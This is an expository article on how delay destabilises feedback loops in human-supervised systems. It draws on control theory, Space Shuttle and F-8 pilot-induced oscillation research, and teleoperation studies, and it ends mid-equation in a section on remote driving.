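# Delay and instability in human-supervised autonomous systems, and the design of selective oversight

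## How delay makes a feedback loop unstable

A human-supervised autonomous system is a machine or program that acts by itself most of the time and leaves certain decisions to a person. Examples include a driverless taxi that asks a remote operator for advice and a coding program that asks before it deletes a file. The person is there to catch errors that the automatic part would miss, but this takes time. The request has to reach the person, who has to notice it, read it and decide, and by then the situation may have changed.

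Delay is only a nuisance in some systems, but in others it is dangerous, because a correction that would have steadied the system if made promptly can disturb it further when it comes late. Control theory, the mathematics of regulating systems by measuring them, gives exact conditions for when this happens, and they are narrower than the everyday use of "instability" suggests. Much of the trouble that delay causes in supervised systems consists of queues, outdated approvals and careless reviewing, which need different remedies.

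In a feedback loop, a system's measured state determines the next correction it receives. For example, a person taking a shower feels the water, compares it with the temperature they want, and turns the tap. The difference between the actual and desired temperatures is the error, and the gain is how strongly the person corrects for a given error, or how far they turn the tap for each degree. A disturbance is a push from outside, such as the shower going cold because somebody runs a tap elsewhere in the house. The loop is stable if the effect of a small disturbance dies out, and unstable if the effect grows, either in wider and wider swings or by moving further and further in one direction.

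Now suppose the water takes ten seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. The bather turns the tap toward hot, feels no change, and turns it further. Ten seconds later, the combined effect of those turns reaches the shower head and the water scalds. The bather then turns the tap too far back, because once again the water doesn't change at first. Mirkin, in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*, lists temperature control among the standard examples of delay and supposes that everybody has experienced it.

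According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a chapter on feedback amplifiers, a feedback loop becomes unstable when the overcorrection is larger than the error that prompted it. The swings then grow exponentially until something limits them, such as the tap reaching its stop. The system then either sticks at the limit or keeps oscillating at a constant size.

A feedback loop can become unstable without any fault in the controller. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) simulated a system whose controller made it follow commands almost perfectly. They then added a slow actuator (the part that carries out the controller's commands) between the controller and the system, leaving the controller unchanged. The combined system became unstable, and the controller amplified the movements it was meant to suppress.

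### The critical delay

Let x be the error, and let the controller push it back toward zero at a rate proportional to its size. Without delay the rate of change of x is −k·x, where k is the gain, and the error shrinks smoothly. After a time of 1/k, the correction time, about 37% of it is left. With a delay of τ seconds the push depends on the error as it was τ seconds ago:

rate of change of x at time t = −k·x(t − τ)

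Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, calls this arguably the simplest nontrivial delay equation. It serves as a model for many more complicated systems because they behave approximately like it near a resting point.

When does the error die out? Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, sets out the standard proof. Try a solution of the form e^(λt). Putting it into the equation gives

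λ = −k·e^(−λτ)

If every λ that satisfies this has a negative real part, disturbances die out; if any has a positive real part, they grow. The boundary lies where λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω, which describes a steady oscillation at frequency ω that neither shrinks nor grows. Substituting iω and separating the real from the imaginary part gives two conditions:

0 = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ)

The first requires ωτ to be π/2, a quarter of a full cycle (larger solutions exist, but the system meets this one first as the delay increases). The sine is then 1, so ω = k, and the boundary is

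kτ = π/2, or about 1.57

The loop is stable when the gain k multiplied by the delay is less than π/2 and unstable when it is greater, so the critical delay for a given gain is π/(2k). At this boundary, one full oscillation lasts four delays, so each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. When the error passes through zero, the correction should stop, but it is at full strength because it is based on the error's peak a quarter of a cycle earlier. It therefore drives the error to an equal peak on the other side.

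The error starts to oscillate at values of kτ well below the stability boundary. According to Haskovec, an error held constant beforehand returns smoothly to zero as long as kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings shrink over time. Beyond 1.57, the swings grow.

If an approval step delays every correction by 30 seconds, the loop is stable only when the gain k is below π/60, about 0.052 per second, which means a correction time of at least 19 seconds. Avoiding overshoot altogether requires a gain of no more than about 0.012 per second, a correction time of 82 seconds. If operators see the system swing with a period near two minutes, four times the delay, they have reason to suspect the approval step.

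Real delays are seldom a single number. Sometimes a correction responds to a blend of older and newer measurements. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that such a loop is stable whenever the same loop with a single fixed delay, equal to the average, is stable. The blend can still cause oscillation at a lower kτ. For exponentially distributed delays, Haskovec cites a limit for smooth return of kτ = 0.25, where τ is now the average delay, compared with 0.37 for a fixed delay. The theorem does not cover delays that vary over time, as a human reviewer's do when the same person answers one request in five seconds and the next in two minutes. A cautious designer will therefore put the longest likely wait into the formula instead of the average.

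### Phase lag and phase margin

Most real loops contain more than a single proportional correction, and engineers usually analyse them by frequency. Any disturbance is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. A wave that travels once round the loop, through the controller and the system and back to the measurement, returns with a different amplitude and a shift in time. This shift, expressed as an angle, is the phase lag. A pure delay does not change the amplitude, but it adds a phase lag equal to the frequency times the delay. A ten-second delay is therefore a small fraction of a cycle for a wave that repeats every hour, but half a cycle for one that repeats every twenty seconds.

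Half a cycle is the critical amount. A correction is supposed to oppose the error, but after a further lag of 180 degrees it comes back in step with the error and reinforces it. Whether the wave then grows depends on its size when it returns. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a wave returns exactly as large as it set out; in most loops slower waves return larger and faster ones smaller. The phase margin is the extra lag, at that frequency, that would bring the total to 180 degrees. Since a delay of τ adds a lag of frequency times τ, Mirkin's lecture arrives at a short formula:

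tolerable extra delay = phase margin (in radians) ÷ crossover frequency

We can check the formula on the simple loop above. The loop's crossover frequency is k, and its lag without delay is 90 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 90 degrees, or π/2 radians. The formula therefore gives a critical delay of π/(2k), as before.

The added delay a loop can tolerate depends on its phase margin divided by its crossover frequency, so faster loops tolerate less delay for the same phase margin. Mirkin compares two loops with phase margins of 135 degrees and crossover frequencies of 0.1 and 10 radians per second. The slow loop stays stable up to an added delay of 23.6 seconds, and the fast one only up to 0.236 seconds. Adding a wait for a person is therefore especially risky in a fast, tightly tuned automatic system, even if its phase margin is large.

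Designers leave a margin between the operating point and the stability boundary. Åström and Murray's textbook chapter *Frequency Domain Analysis* gives 30 to 60 degrees as a reasonable phase margin. To keep 60 degrees in the 30-second approval example, the delay can add only 30 degrees of phase lag out of the 90 available. The gain then has to stay below 0.0175 per second, and the correction time rises to 57 seconds, three times the theoretical minimum.

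The formula can overestimate the tolerable delay when a loop has several crossover frequencies, because the crossover with the smallest phase margin may not be the one where delay first causes instability. *Time Delays in Control Systems*, a set of course notes by Mirkin (2024), gives an example in which the textbook calculation yields a tolerable delay of about 121 time units, but the true limit is 0.432. The loop has two more crossovers at much higher frequencies, where the phase margins are larger but a much shorter delay eliminates them. The safe procedure is to divide the phase margin by the frequency at every crossover and take the smallest result.

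### Systems that run away by themselves

The system considered so far stays put when left alone, so the operator can always manage delay by lowering the gain and accepting slower correction. The operator cannot do this with a stick balanced on a palm, because the stick falls faster the further it has fallen. A correction that is too weak will fail to save it, as will one that is too late.

Let the error grow by itself at a rate a, so that the equation becomes

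rate of change of x at time t = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

The gain k must now exceed a, or the correction never overcomes the growth. The same substitution as before gives the upper boundary: a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first yields tan(ωτ) = ω/a. For angles between zero and a right angle the tangent is always larger than the angle itself, so ωτ is smaller than ω/a, and the frequency cancels:

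aτ < 1

An error that doubles every 10 seconds grows at a rate of 0.069 per second, and proportional correction can stabilize it only if the delay is below 14.4 seconds, whatever the gain. As the delay approaches that limit, the range of gains that work narrows. Mirkin's course notes give the exact stability condition, which works out as follows for this example.

| Delay | Gain must exceed (per second) | Gain must stay below (per second) |
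|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.069 | 1.53 |
| 5 seconds | 0.069 | 0.27 |
| 10 seconds | 0.069 | 0.116 |
| 14 seconds | 0.069 | 0.072 |

At 14 seconds the permissible range is less than 5% wide, and no human operator or real machine holds its gain that precisely.

If a controller responds to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size, the limit rises from aτ = 1 to aτ = 2, or about 29 seconds in the example. Mirkin shows that no linear controller with fixed settings can exceed 2 if it has to work at every delay from zero up to the limit. For systems with several runaway tendencies, the exact limit was still an open problem when Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2019) developed better estimates of it in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay*. In theory, the limit does not apply to controllers whose settings change over time, but Mirkin regards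 the known method as impractical. He also warns that the controllers that come closest to the limit correct extremely slowly, so pursuing the longest tolerable delay for its own sake "does not make much engineering sense".

Another approach is to predict the effect of corrections that have not yet taken effect. In 1957 Otto Smith proposed a controller that does this with a model of the system, like a bather who remembers how far they have already turned the tap. If the model and the assumed delay are both right, the delay drops out of the stability calculation. The original design fails for most runaway systems, but later versions handle them. The weak point is the assumed delay. In Mirkin's worked example, on a system that stays put when left alone, raising the gain never takes the phase margin below 60 degrees, but it shrinks the error in the assumed delay that the loop can tolerate toward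 zero. Prediction is therefore a poor match for a human reviewer, whose next answer may take twice as long as the last.

Prediction also doesn't undo the growth that happens during the delay. According to Åström and Murray, whichever controller stabilises such a system, the loop magnifies measurement errors at its worst frequency by at least e^(aτ), the factor by which the error grows in one delay. With a doubling time of 10 seconds and a delay of 30 seconds, that factor is 8. For a robust design, Åström and Murray want aτ below about 0.3, which in the running example limits the delay to about 4.3 seconds rather than 14.

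### Where the person stands in the loop

Which delay goes into these formulas depends on the person's job, and three arrangements are common.

A person who steers a system, such as a pilot flying by hand, is its controller. They observe the system's state and choose each correction. The delay is the total time between a change in the system and the moment the correction takes effect, including the time taken by the sensor, the transmission, the display, the person's reaction, and the machinery that carries out the command. Stability also depends on the person's gain, which is how strongly they respond to an error of a given size. Someone who makes large corrections for small errors can destabilise a loop that would stay steady under an operator who makes smaller ones.

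When a person's job is approval, the automatic system measures, works out an action, and then waits for the person to allow or refuse it. The point where it waits is called an approval gate. The person judges whether the action is right, but the system sets its size and direction. All the time between the measurement and the permitted action counts as delay, including the time the request sits unread.

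In the third arrangement, a person watches the system and can step in. The automatic loop runs at its own speed, and the watcher's delay matters only when the loop goes wrong. That delay lasts from the start of the error until the watcher has noticed it, understood it and intervened successfully. If the error doubles every 10 seconds and becomes harmful at twenty times its starting size, the watcher has about 43 seconds to do all this. The human delay therefore falls in emergencies, when the system may be diverging fastest.

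### Does the world wait?

An approval gate adds delay by definition. Whether that delay acts as a control delay, with a critical value beyond which the loop fails, depends on what happens to the system while the request is pending.

Delay slows a feedback loop but does not make it unstable if nothing changes during the wait. Suppose a program wants to reorganise an archive that nobody else uses, and does nothing further until it has an answer. When the answer comes, the archive is as the program last measured it, so the action still fits. If each action removes a fraction g of the remaining error, the error after one round is (1 − g) times what it was, and it dies out for any g between 0 and 2, however long the wait. An hour's delay makes the work an hour slower, and requests form a queue if many compete for the same reviewer.

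Even when nothing else changes, a program can overcorrect, as the bather does, if it keeps sending requests while earlier ones are pending. Suppose a warehouse is 100 items short of its target stock. An ordering program checks the stock each morning and asks permission to order 100 items, and it does this for five days before the first approval comes through. If the manager then approves all five requests, each reasonable by itself, the warehouse ends up 400 items over its target. The stock would have stayed constant without these orders, so the overlapping corrections caused the instability. Allowing only one pending request per quantity, or having the program count what it has already asked for, removes the problem even if the manager is no faster.

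If a purchasing program asks for approval to buy at a price that drifts by a cent a minute, and the buyer would accept a difference of up to five cents, the approval is good for five minutes. After that it is stale, because it was given for conditions that no longer exist. The error is roughly the speed of the drift times the delay, and it does not grow beyond that as long as corrections do not overlap. Checking the price again just before buying, and letting the approval lapse if the price has moved outside the limit, removes most of this error.

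Fully automatic systems have the same difficulty. In the flight experiments of van Beers and colleagues, a drone's controller ran 1,000 times a second, but it received measurements of position and orientation over a wireless link only 100 to 200 times a second, with occasional dropouts. Between updates, the controller kept using the last values, which could differ from the drone's true state. Information becomes outdated sooner when the thing it describes changes faster, so for a drone even hundredths of a second can matter.

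Delay is dangerous when errors grow on their own. Consider a gate that handles one correction at a time, each equal to the error measured when the request was sent. If the error doubles during the wait, the correction removes only half of it, leaving as much error as before. The remaining error shrinks with each round if the wait is shorter and grows if it is longer, so the gate works only if the answer arrives in less than one doubling time, which is 10 seconds in the running example.

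Scaling up the correction in advance helps in principle. During a 30-second wait, the error grows to eight times its measured size, so the approved correction should be eight times the measured error. The next round starts from an error smaller than the one measured only if the correction is between seven and nine times the measured error. Staying in that range requires accurate forecasts of both the growth and the reviewer's response time, and few approval systems include either forecast. For a diverging system, it is usually better to have an automatic action limit the error before anyone reviews it.

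### A slow loop around a fast one

Engineers build many controllers in layers for this reason. The drive of a large telescope, for example, may have one loop that regulates motor current, a second around it that regulates speed, and a third around both that regulates where the telescope points. A common design rule is to make each outer loop at least three to five times slower than the loop inside it. The inner loop has then nearly settled before the outer loop makes its next significant change, so the designer of the outer loop can assume that the inner loop follows commands.

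The same arrangement lets a person with slow reactions control an unstable machine. A remote-controlled self-balancing robot, for example, falls over in about a second if left alone, so an operator with a two-second delay could not keep it upright by approving each movement of its wheels. With an automatic on-board loop correcting the tilt many times a second, the robot stays where it is until told to move. The limit aτ < 1 still applies to the on-board loop, but that loop's delay is tiny. The operator's loop, which sets the destination, only has to meet the milder condition that kτ stays well below π/2, and the operator can always meet it by correcting more gently.

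The phase margin determines how much faster the inner loop must be than the supervisor. The supervisor in the earlier example has a 30-second delay and a correction time of 57 seconds. An inner loop with a correction time of one second adds about 1 degree of lag at the supervisor's crossover frequency, which hardly matters. An inner loop that takes 20 seconds adds about 19 degrees, nearly a third of the 60-degree margin.

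This protection lasts only while the supervisor changes targets slowly and the inner loop keeps working. A supervisor who impatiently changes the target again before the last change has taken effect raises the gain of the outer loop, and can make it oscillate even if the inner loop works perfectly. The inner loop can also stop working. Åström and Murray describe a car on cruise control climbing a hill too steep for its engine. Once the throttle is fully open, the feedback loop is broken, because a change in speed no longer changes the throttle. The car merely slows down, but if the automatic loop was preventing a runaway, the runaway resumes. The supervisor then faces the original limit on delay with a response time chosen for the much easier job of setting targets.

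## Added delay in aircraft controls

Many modern aircraft have a slow human control loop around a fast automatic one. The pilot uses the stick to command how the aircraft should move, and a computer adjusts the control surfaces (the hinged parts of the wings and tail) many times a second until the aircraft moves that way. Engineers call this fly-by-wire because electrical signals replace the cables and rods that once connected the stick to the surfaces. In 1972 NASA converted an F-8 fighter into the first digital fly-by-wire aircraft to fly without a mechanical backup. The computer can steady an aircraft that would be unstable without it, which lets designers make the tail smaller and save weight.

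The computer also adds its processing time to the delay between the pilot's input and the movement of the control surfaces. *Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000), a history of the F-8 project, attributes this delay to converting signals into digital form and back, calculating the command, the length of the wires and the lag of the hydraulics. *Active Control Technology Experience With the Space Shuttle in the Landing Regime* (Powers, 1984) reports that the Shuttle's filters for keeping structural vibration out of the feedback added a significant further delay.

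These delays add up to a few tenths of a second, enough to matter to a pilot making several corrections in the last seconds before touchdown. Like the bather with the tap, the pilot overcorrects one way and then the other, which pilots call a pilot-induced oscillation.

### The Enterprise landing

On 26 October 1977, Apollo 13 astronaut Fred Haise was landing the Enterprise, a Space Shuttle prototype that a Boeing 747 had carried up and released to glide down. The first four such flights had ended uneventfully on a dry lakebed, and pilots had rated the pitch control at about 2 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (control will be lost). The fifth flight required a precise landing on a concrete runway, and Haise had only one attempt because the Enterprise had no engines.

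Smith (1981) reconstructed the landing in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing*. Haise moved the hand controller to adjust the rate of descent, and the nose began to swing up and down about once every two seconds. The main wheels touched, the Enterprise rolled to the right, and a second, side-to-side oscillation began. The two oscillations together lasted more than 12 seconds before the craft settled on the runway.

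Tomayko gives a delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds between a stick movement and the response of the control surfaces. Smith cites an estimate of up to 380 milliseconds for the control system, which counts the sluggish response of components as pure delay. Part of the delay arose because the computer read the hand controller only 12.5 times a second, so it could take up to 80 milliseconds to register a movement. Haise also had poor information about his height. On a delta-winged aircraft, the surfaces that raise the nose reduce lift at first, and the Shuttle's cockpit is close to the point around which the craft rotates. According to Powers, the pilot could not detect any vertical motion until about half a second after a pitch command.

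The control system then made the oscillation worse. Its designers had made the stick less sensitive near the centre and more sensitive toward the ends of its travel, so the gain rose as Haise's movements grew. Those movements soon commanded the elevons, the surfaces on the wing's trailing edge that control both pitch and roll, to move faster than the software's limit of 20 degrees per second. The elevons were then still moving toward the old position when he reversed the stick, so the reversal took effect late. Smith calculated that this added about 50 degrees of phase lag, equivalent to another 0.3 seconds of delay at 3 radians per second, roughly the frequency of Haise's oscillation. Pitch commands also took priority in using the elevons' limited speed, which left too little for controlling roll.

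### The crossover model

How much delay can a pilot tolerate? The usual starting point is the crossover model, which the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed from measurements of people tracking a moving target. They found that operators adapt to the machine they control. If the aircraft turns at a rate proportional to the stick's deflection, the pilot simply moves the stick in proportion to the error. If the aircraft is more sluggish, the pilot also responds to how fast the error is changing. In both cases the combination of pilot and aircraft behaves, near its crossover frequency, like an integrator with a delay:

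rate of change of the aircraft's position or angle at time t = ω_c × (error at time t − τ)

Here ω_c is the crossover frequency and τ is the total delay, including the pilot's reaction time. This is the simple delay equation from the first section with ω_c in place of the gain k. With 57.3 degrees to the radian, its phase margin is

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c × τ

A pilot who works at a crossover of 3 radians per second with a total delay of 0.3 seconds loses 52 degrees of phase to the delay. This leaves a margin of about 38 degrees, which is within the usual design range. If a new flight computer adds 0.2 seconds, the loss rises to 86 degrees and the margin falls to about 4. The aircraft is still just stable, but any swing dies out slowly, and another 0.024 seconds of delay would make it grow. To restore the 38-degree margin, the pilot has to lower the crossover to 1.8 radians per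 second, which means correcting each error at 60% of the former rate.

| Crossover frequency (radians per second) | Phase margin with 0.3 s delay | Phase margin with 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73° | 61° |
| 2 | 56° | 33° |
| 3 | 38° | 4° |
| 4 | 21° | unstable |

The model roughly fits the Enterprise landing. A steady oscillation with a two-second period implies a total delay of half a second, which could plausibly consist of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds in the controls and about as much from the pilot. The match can't be exact, because the model assumes that the control surfaces keep up with the commands.

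When control surfaces can't move fast enough to follow the pilot's commands, the aircraft's behavior changes abruptly. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) found rate-limited surfaces in most of the severe oscillations for which flight recordings exist. Most of the pilots described the onset as sudden, and the aircraft may have flown superbly until then. Powers reports that almost no oscillations grew slowly in simulations of the Shuttle. Once one began to diverge, it quickly ended in loss of control. A pilot therefore can't count on mild wobbling as a warning.

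### The F-8 experiments

After the Enterprise landing, the Shuttle programme asked NASA's F-8 team to find out how much delay pilots could handle. The F-8 could imitate the Shuttle's steep, fast approach, and its computer could delay the pilot's commands by a chosen amount. In April 1978 four pilots flew 57 high-speed approaches in under two weeks. Tomayko estimates that the Enterprise would have needed more than a year to fly that many.

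*In-Flight Evaluation of Pure Time Delays in Pitch and Roll* (Berry, 1985) describes an experiment on an F-8 aircraft with 16 flights and 170 evaluations. The aircraft already had a delay of about 130 milliseconds between the stick and the control surface, and the pilots could add 20, 60, 100, 140 or 200 milliseconds, separately in pitch and roll. The software inserted the added delay before the point where the computer compares the pilot's command with the aircraft's motion, so the automatic stabilising loop ran at its normal speed and only the pilot's loop became slower.

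The pilots flew four tasks. In a normal landing, they could touch down anywhere on a runway 15,000 feet long. In a spot landing, they aimed for a marker 5,000 feet along the runway. In an offset landing, they approached in line with the runway's edge, began moving across to the centre line at a height of 100 feet, and aimed for the same marker. The fourth task was formation flying, in which they moved quickly into a refuelling position near another aircraft and tried to stay there.

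Pilots gave worse ratings as delay increased, but how much worse depended on the task. For roll in calm air, added delay did the least harm in normal and spot landings, more in offset landings and the most in formation flying. Roll control was even more sensitive to delay in turbulence, because side gusts pushed the aircraft off the centre line and the pilot had to bring it back. With only 60 milliseconds added, a crosswind gust near the ground set off a roll oscillation, and the pilot gave a rating of 6, meaning that even adequate performance took extensive effort. In formation, with 140 milliseconds added, a pilot gave a 7 and could stop the oscillation only by abandoning the task. Pitch control was most sensitive to delay in offset landings, and turbulence made little difference.

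The pilots knew which delay they had selected and usually flew the delays in ascending order, so they may have expected each setting to be worse than the last. Berry replies that they were experienced test pilots, did not know each other's ratings, and gave similar ratings when they repeated a setting. But an expectation shared by all four pilots could also have made their ratings consistent. The oscillations in the flight recordings are better evidence because they do not depend on the pilots' ratings.

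A flight on 18 April 1978 with 100 milliseconds of added delay nearly ended in a crash. The pilot, John Manke, had long experience of landing wingless research gliders. After touching the runway at 265 knots and taking off again, he raised the nose a little too far and corrected so strongly that the F-8 almost came down nose first. The jolt to the landing gear had also caused the software to switch to a control mode with poorer handling. Manke turned off the added delay and re-engaged the automatic pitch stabilisation, but the nose swung up and down more than five times before he recovered.

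### Why urgency makes it worse

A pilot who needs to be very accurate corrects harder and sooner. In the crossover model this raises ω_c, which reduces the phase margin. With half a second of delay, the table shows the margin falling from 33 degrees at 2 radians per second to 4 degrees at 3. The same delay in the same aircraft can therefore be harmless on a relaxed approach but dangerous over the runway. Smith and Sarrafian (1986), in *Effect of Time Delay on Flying Qualities*, report that in the F-8's landings, ratings worsened much more steeply with delay when the pilot had to be precise. Precise landings in another research aircraft, the NT-33, gave similar results. A fixed-base simulator using the NT-33's task showed only the gentler trend of the F-8's relaxed landings.

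Urgency is also hard to reproduce in a test. Thousands of hours of Shuttle simulation had not exposed the problem, though Smith notes that an analysis of the Shuttle's aerodynamics had predicted it and some simulator studies had shown a tendency toward it. After the Enterprise landing, NASA tried to recreate the oscillation in a moving-base simulator, a cockpit on a platform that tilts and shifts. Powers (1984) reports in *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* that pilots made normal landings in it with little trouble. The oscillation did appear when the same model of the Shuttle was programmed into a real aircraft that imitated the Shuttle's motions. Powers thought that ground simulation could not produce the same urgency, and concluded that only flight tests were reliable for landings of this kind and that even these needed an artificially hard task.

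Ground simulators were still useful. When pilots had to hold a tight formation instead of landing, the moving-base simulator and the imitating aircraft gave very similar results. NASA's engineers later reproduced the Enterprise oscillation on a fixed simulator by giving pilots ten seconds to settle on a target 100 feet away without overshooting. They had to adjust the distance and time until the frequencies matched those of the actual landing, so the method works only for an oscillation already recorded in flight.

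### Limits on delay

In 1980 the US military added delay limits to its specification for handling qualities, MIL-F-8785C. After a sudden force on the stick, the aircraft had to begin responding within 0.10 seconds for Level 1 (satisfactory), 0.20 seconds for Level 2 (acceptable, with more work for the pilot) and 0.25 seconds for Level 3 (still controllable). By Tomayko's figures, the Enterprise would have fallen between Level 2 and outright failure. Berry's comparison with the F-8 results suggested that the limits were about right for roll and perhaps too strict for pitch.

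Smith and Sarrafian object that a single set of delay limits for all aircraft and tasks is incomplete, and that the specification did not define precisely how to measure the delay. The experimental X-29A had enough delay to fall in Level 3, but its pilots rated it around the boundary between Levels 1 and 2. Nearly half of its delay came from the springs and dampers that give the stick its feel. In a follow-up test, a pilot who did not know the settings flew 17 approaches in a modified Learjet. With a total delay of 0.27 seconds, he rated it 4 when a slow stick contributed much of the delay, and 7 when most of the delay came after the stick. At 0.15 seconds, how the delay was divided made no difference.

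One explanation is that the slow stick smoothed the start of each roll. Another is that pilots can feel the stick moving and so compensate for its lag, but cannot sense a delay inside a computer. A single flight is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that two systems with the same total delay can be very different to control.

### Remedies

Shortening the delay is the most direct remedy. The F/A-18 fighter had delay problems in early tests. Its designers halved the delay by revising the control software, partly by making it respond to the stick's position instead of the force on it. Engineers used the F-8 results in setting limits on the Shuttle computer's sampling interval and calculation time.

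NASA also lowered the gain, but only when an oscillation seemed likely. A filter in the Shuttle's software estimated the frequency of the pilot's back-and-forth stick movements. It divided the average size of the stick's rate of change by the average size of its movement, which gives the frequency for a sine wave. As the estimate approached the frequency of the oscillation, the filter reduced the effect of large stick movements. The estimate took two to three seconds, longer than one full swing at the Enterprise's frequency, so the filter could limit an oscillation but not prevent the first overshoot. Powers thought it protected against large swings near the ground but otherwise did little to improve handling.

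The filter also helped keep the elevons below their speed limit by reducing large, rapid commands. Designers can instead directly limit how fast a command changes, but a simple limit recreates the original problem. The limited command falls behind the stick, just as the elevons fell behind Haise's commands.

The easiest change was to the landing task. NASA stopped asking Shuttle pilots to land on a fixed spot and let the touchdown point depend on speed, so the pilots no longer had to make such rapid corrections.

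### Whose error?

According to NASA's fact sheet on the F-8, these oscillations occur when a pilot "over-controls an aircraft". That describes the stick movements correctly, but it implies that a better pilot would have avoided the oscillations. The National Research Council committee preferred the term "pilot-involved oscillation". It attributed some events to pilot error, when the pilot's way of controlling the aircraft is wrong for the task, but most severe ones to deficiencies in design. After an event, analysts can often find a sequence of actions that would have saved the situation, but the committee argued that a pilot usually can't work out and carry out that sequence in the time available.

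The evidence mostly supports the committee. In the crossover model, the same pilot can be stable in one aircraft and unstable in another that has a longer delay. The F-8 flights showed this with some of the most skilled pilots available, who performed worse when the engineers added delay. Manke turned the delay off as part of his recovery. Haise could in principle have stopped correcting, but he was a few feet above a runway in an aircraft that could not go around.

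Blaming pilots can also hide faults in the aircraft. The committee suspected that airline and military pilots often blame such oscillations on their own flying and don't report them. Almost every new fly-by-wire aircraft had shown some adverse interaction with its pilots during development, yet reports from aircraft in service were very rare. The manufacturers may have fixed the faults, but the committee could not confirm this because aircraft in service carried much poorer recording equipment than test aircraft. The committee also warned that skilled test pilots may compensate for a defect without noticing it. Tom McMurtry, one of the F-8 pilots, was surprised at how well he could adapt to bad settings by pulsing the controls.

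### Warning signs

In *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*, Bachelder and Aponso (2022) wrote that there was still no reliable quantitative method for predicting these oscillations before anyone flies the aircraft, and they proposed a new measure. They point out that designers cannot know in advance the exact frequency at which a pilot will work. In the crossover model, this means that ω_c is uncertain, so the critical delay is too.

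An alternative is to monitor a system during operation for signs that it is losing stability. In their drone experiment, published in December 2025, van Beers and colleagues tested a statistical signal that needs no model of the aircraft. As a system approaches instability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive measurements become more alike. They measured this similarity, called lag-1 autocorrelation, in the speeds of the drone's four rotors over a moving window of 0.6 seconds.

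The experiment comprised 247 autonomous flights of about a minute each, with either intact propellers or one propeller missing 10% or 15% of its blade. At 30% damage the drone consistently flew out of control, and at 15% it occasionally did so in demanding conditions. At 10% it followed its course almost as well as an intact drone, so the damage was not apparent from its flight path. The autocorrelation, however, rose with damage. A rotor's median value from a randomly chosen damaged flight was higher than one from a randomly chosen intact flight 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, compared with the 50% expected if damage had no effect. The difference is clear over many flights, but an operator could learn little from a single reading at 10% damage.

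The experiment varied damage, not delay. Added delay should also slow a system's recovery as the delay nears its critical value, but nobody has shown with these drones that the signal would reveal this slowing in time. The researchers also calculated the signal only after the flights. The signal does not identify the cause of a problem or show how near the limit is. A rise means only that the drone is less stable than when intact, and a drone already close to the limit could lose control before any meaningful rise appeared.

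## Driving vehicles and rovers from far away

A pilot about to land has to keep correcting because the aircraft keeps flying. Someone operating a robot arm remotely can instead make one movement, stop, and look at the result before making the next. This keeps the control loop stable even with a delay of several seconds, provided that the arm and everything around it stay still while the operator waits.

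### Move and wait

In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people operate a robot arm when they see its movements late. In one experiment, volunteers picked up a small block with delays of 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. When there was a delay, they switched from steering the arm continuously to moving it part of the way, waiting to see where it had gone, and moving it again.

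Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, reports that Ferrell's operators did this so consistently that he could predict how long they would take. The prediction is approximately

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

A ten-second task that needs six waits takes about 30 seconds if the reaction time is 0.2 seconds and the delay is 3.2 seconds. The delay slows the work, but the error does not grow, because each movement starts from a settled position.

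Ferrell's arm was very simple, so Black repeated the test with one that copied the full movement of the operator's arm and hand. He delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video recorder and playing the tape back on a second one 26 inches further along. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole over a peg. All three began alternating between moving and waiting without being told to. Their first movements were too large, but they overshot less with practice. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the delay slowed them most in the final positioning, where they needed many small movements.

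Waiting was difficult because the robot arm copied the student's hand at all times. The student had to hold still for 3.5 seconds, and even breathing could shift the arm enough to spoil a precise alignment. Black stopped and repeated any trial in which a student made a serious mistake, so his times describe only successful attempts and don't show whether delay made failures more common.

Moving and waiting works only when the task allows pauses. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes a remote surgery test in which people followed a path with an instrument. When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, they began to move and pause, which took longer but kept them accurate. The experimenters then imposed a pace and a 90-second limit to prevent the pauses. Accuracy fell substantially at delays above 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish in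 time.

### Goals instead of movements

Under the formula, the operator could also save time by waiting less often. Suppose the operator could tell the arm to grasp the block, and a computer next to the arm could guide the gripper using its own sensors. The operator would then wait once per goal instead of once per movement, and the 30-second task would take about 13 seconds if the computer were as quick as a person.

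Ferrell and Sheridan developed this idea in 1967 as supervisory control. The person sets goals, watches the results, and occasionally changes the program or takes over. The machine handles the fast corrections by itself, but only for short periods and under restricted conditions. Supervisory control is useful even without a transmission delay, because a gripper has to tighten on a slipping object faster than a distant person can react.

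Supervisory control is the arrangement described in the first section, in which a slow loop runs around a fast one. *Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term when the human loop takes far longer than the machine loop, and "shared control" when the two take about the same time. Robotaxi companies use a form of supervisory control when their remote staff advise a car instead of steering it.

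### Steering a car through a delay

Sometimes a remote driver does have to steer, for example because the car's own software has failed. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024), in *Act-and-Wait Strategy for Mitigating the Effect of Latency in Remote Driving*, simulated a car that has to return to a straight line, as it would at the end of a lane change. The driver in the simulation is a formula that sets the steering from the car's sideways distance from the line (the offset) and the angle between its heading and the line. For small angles, the model is

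rate of change of offset = v × heading

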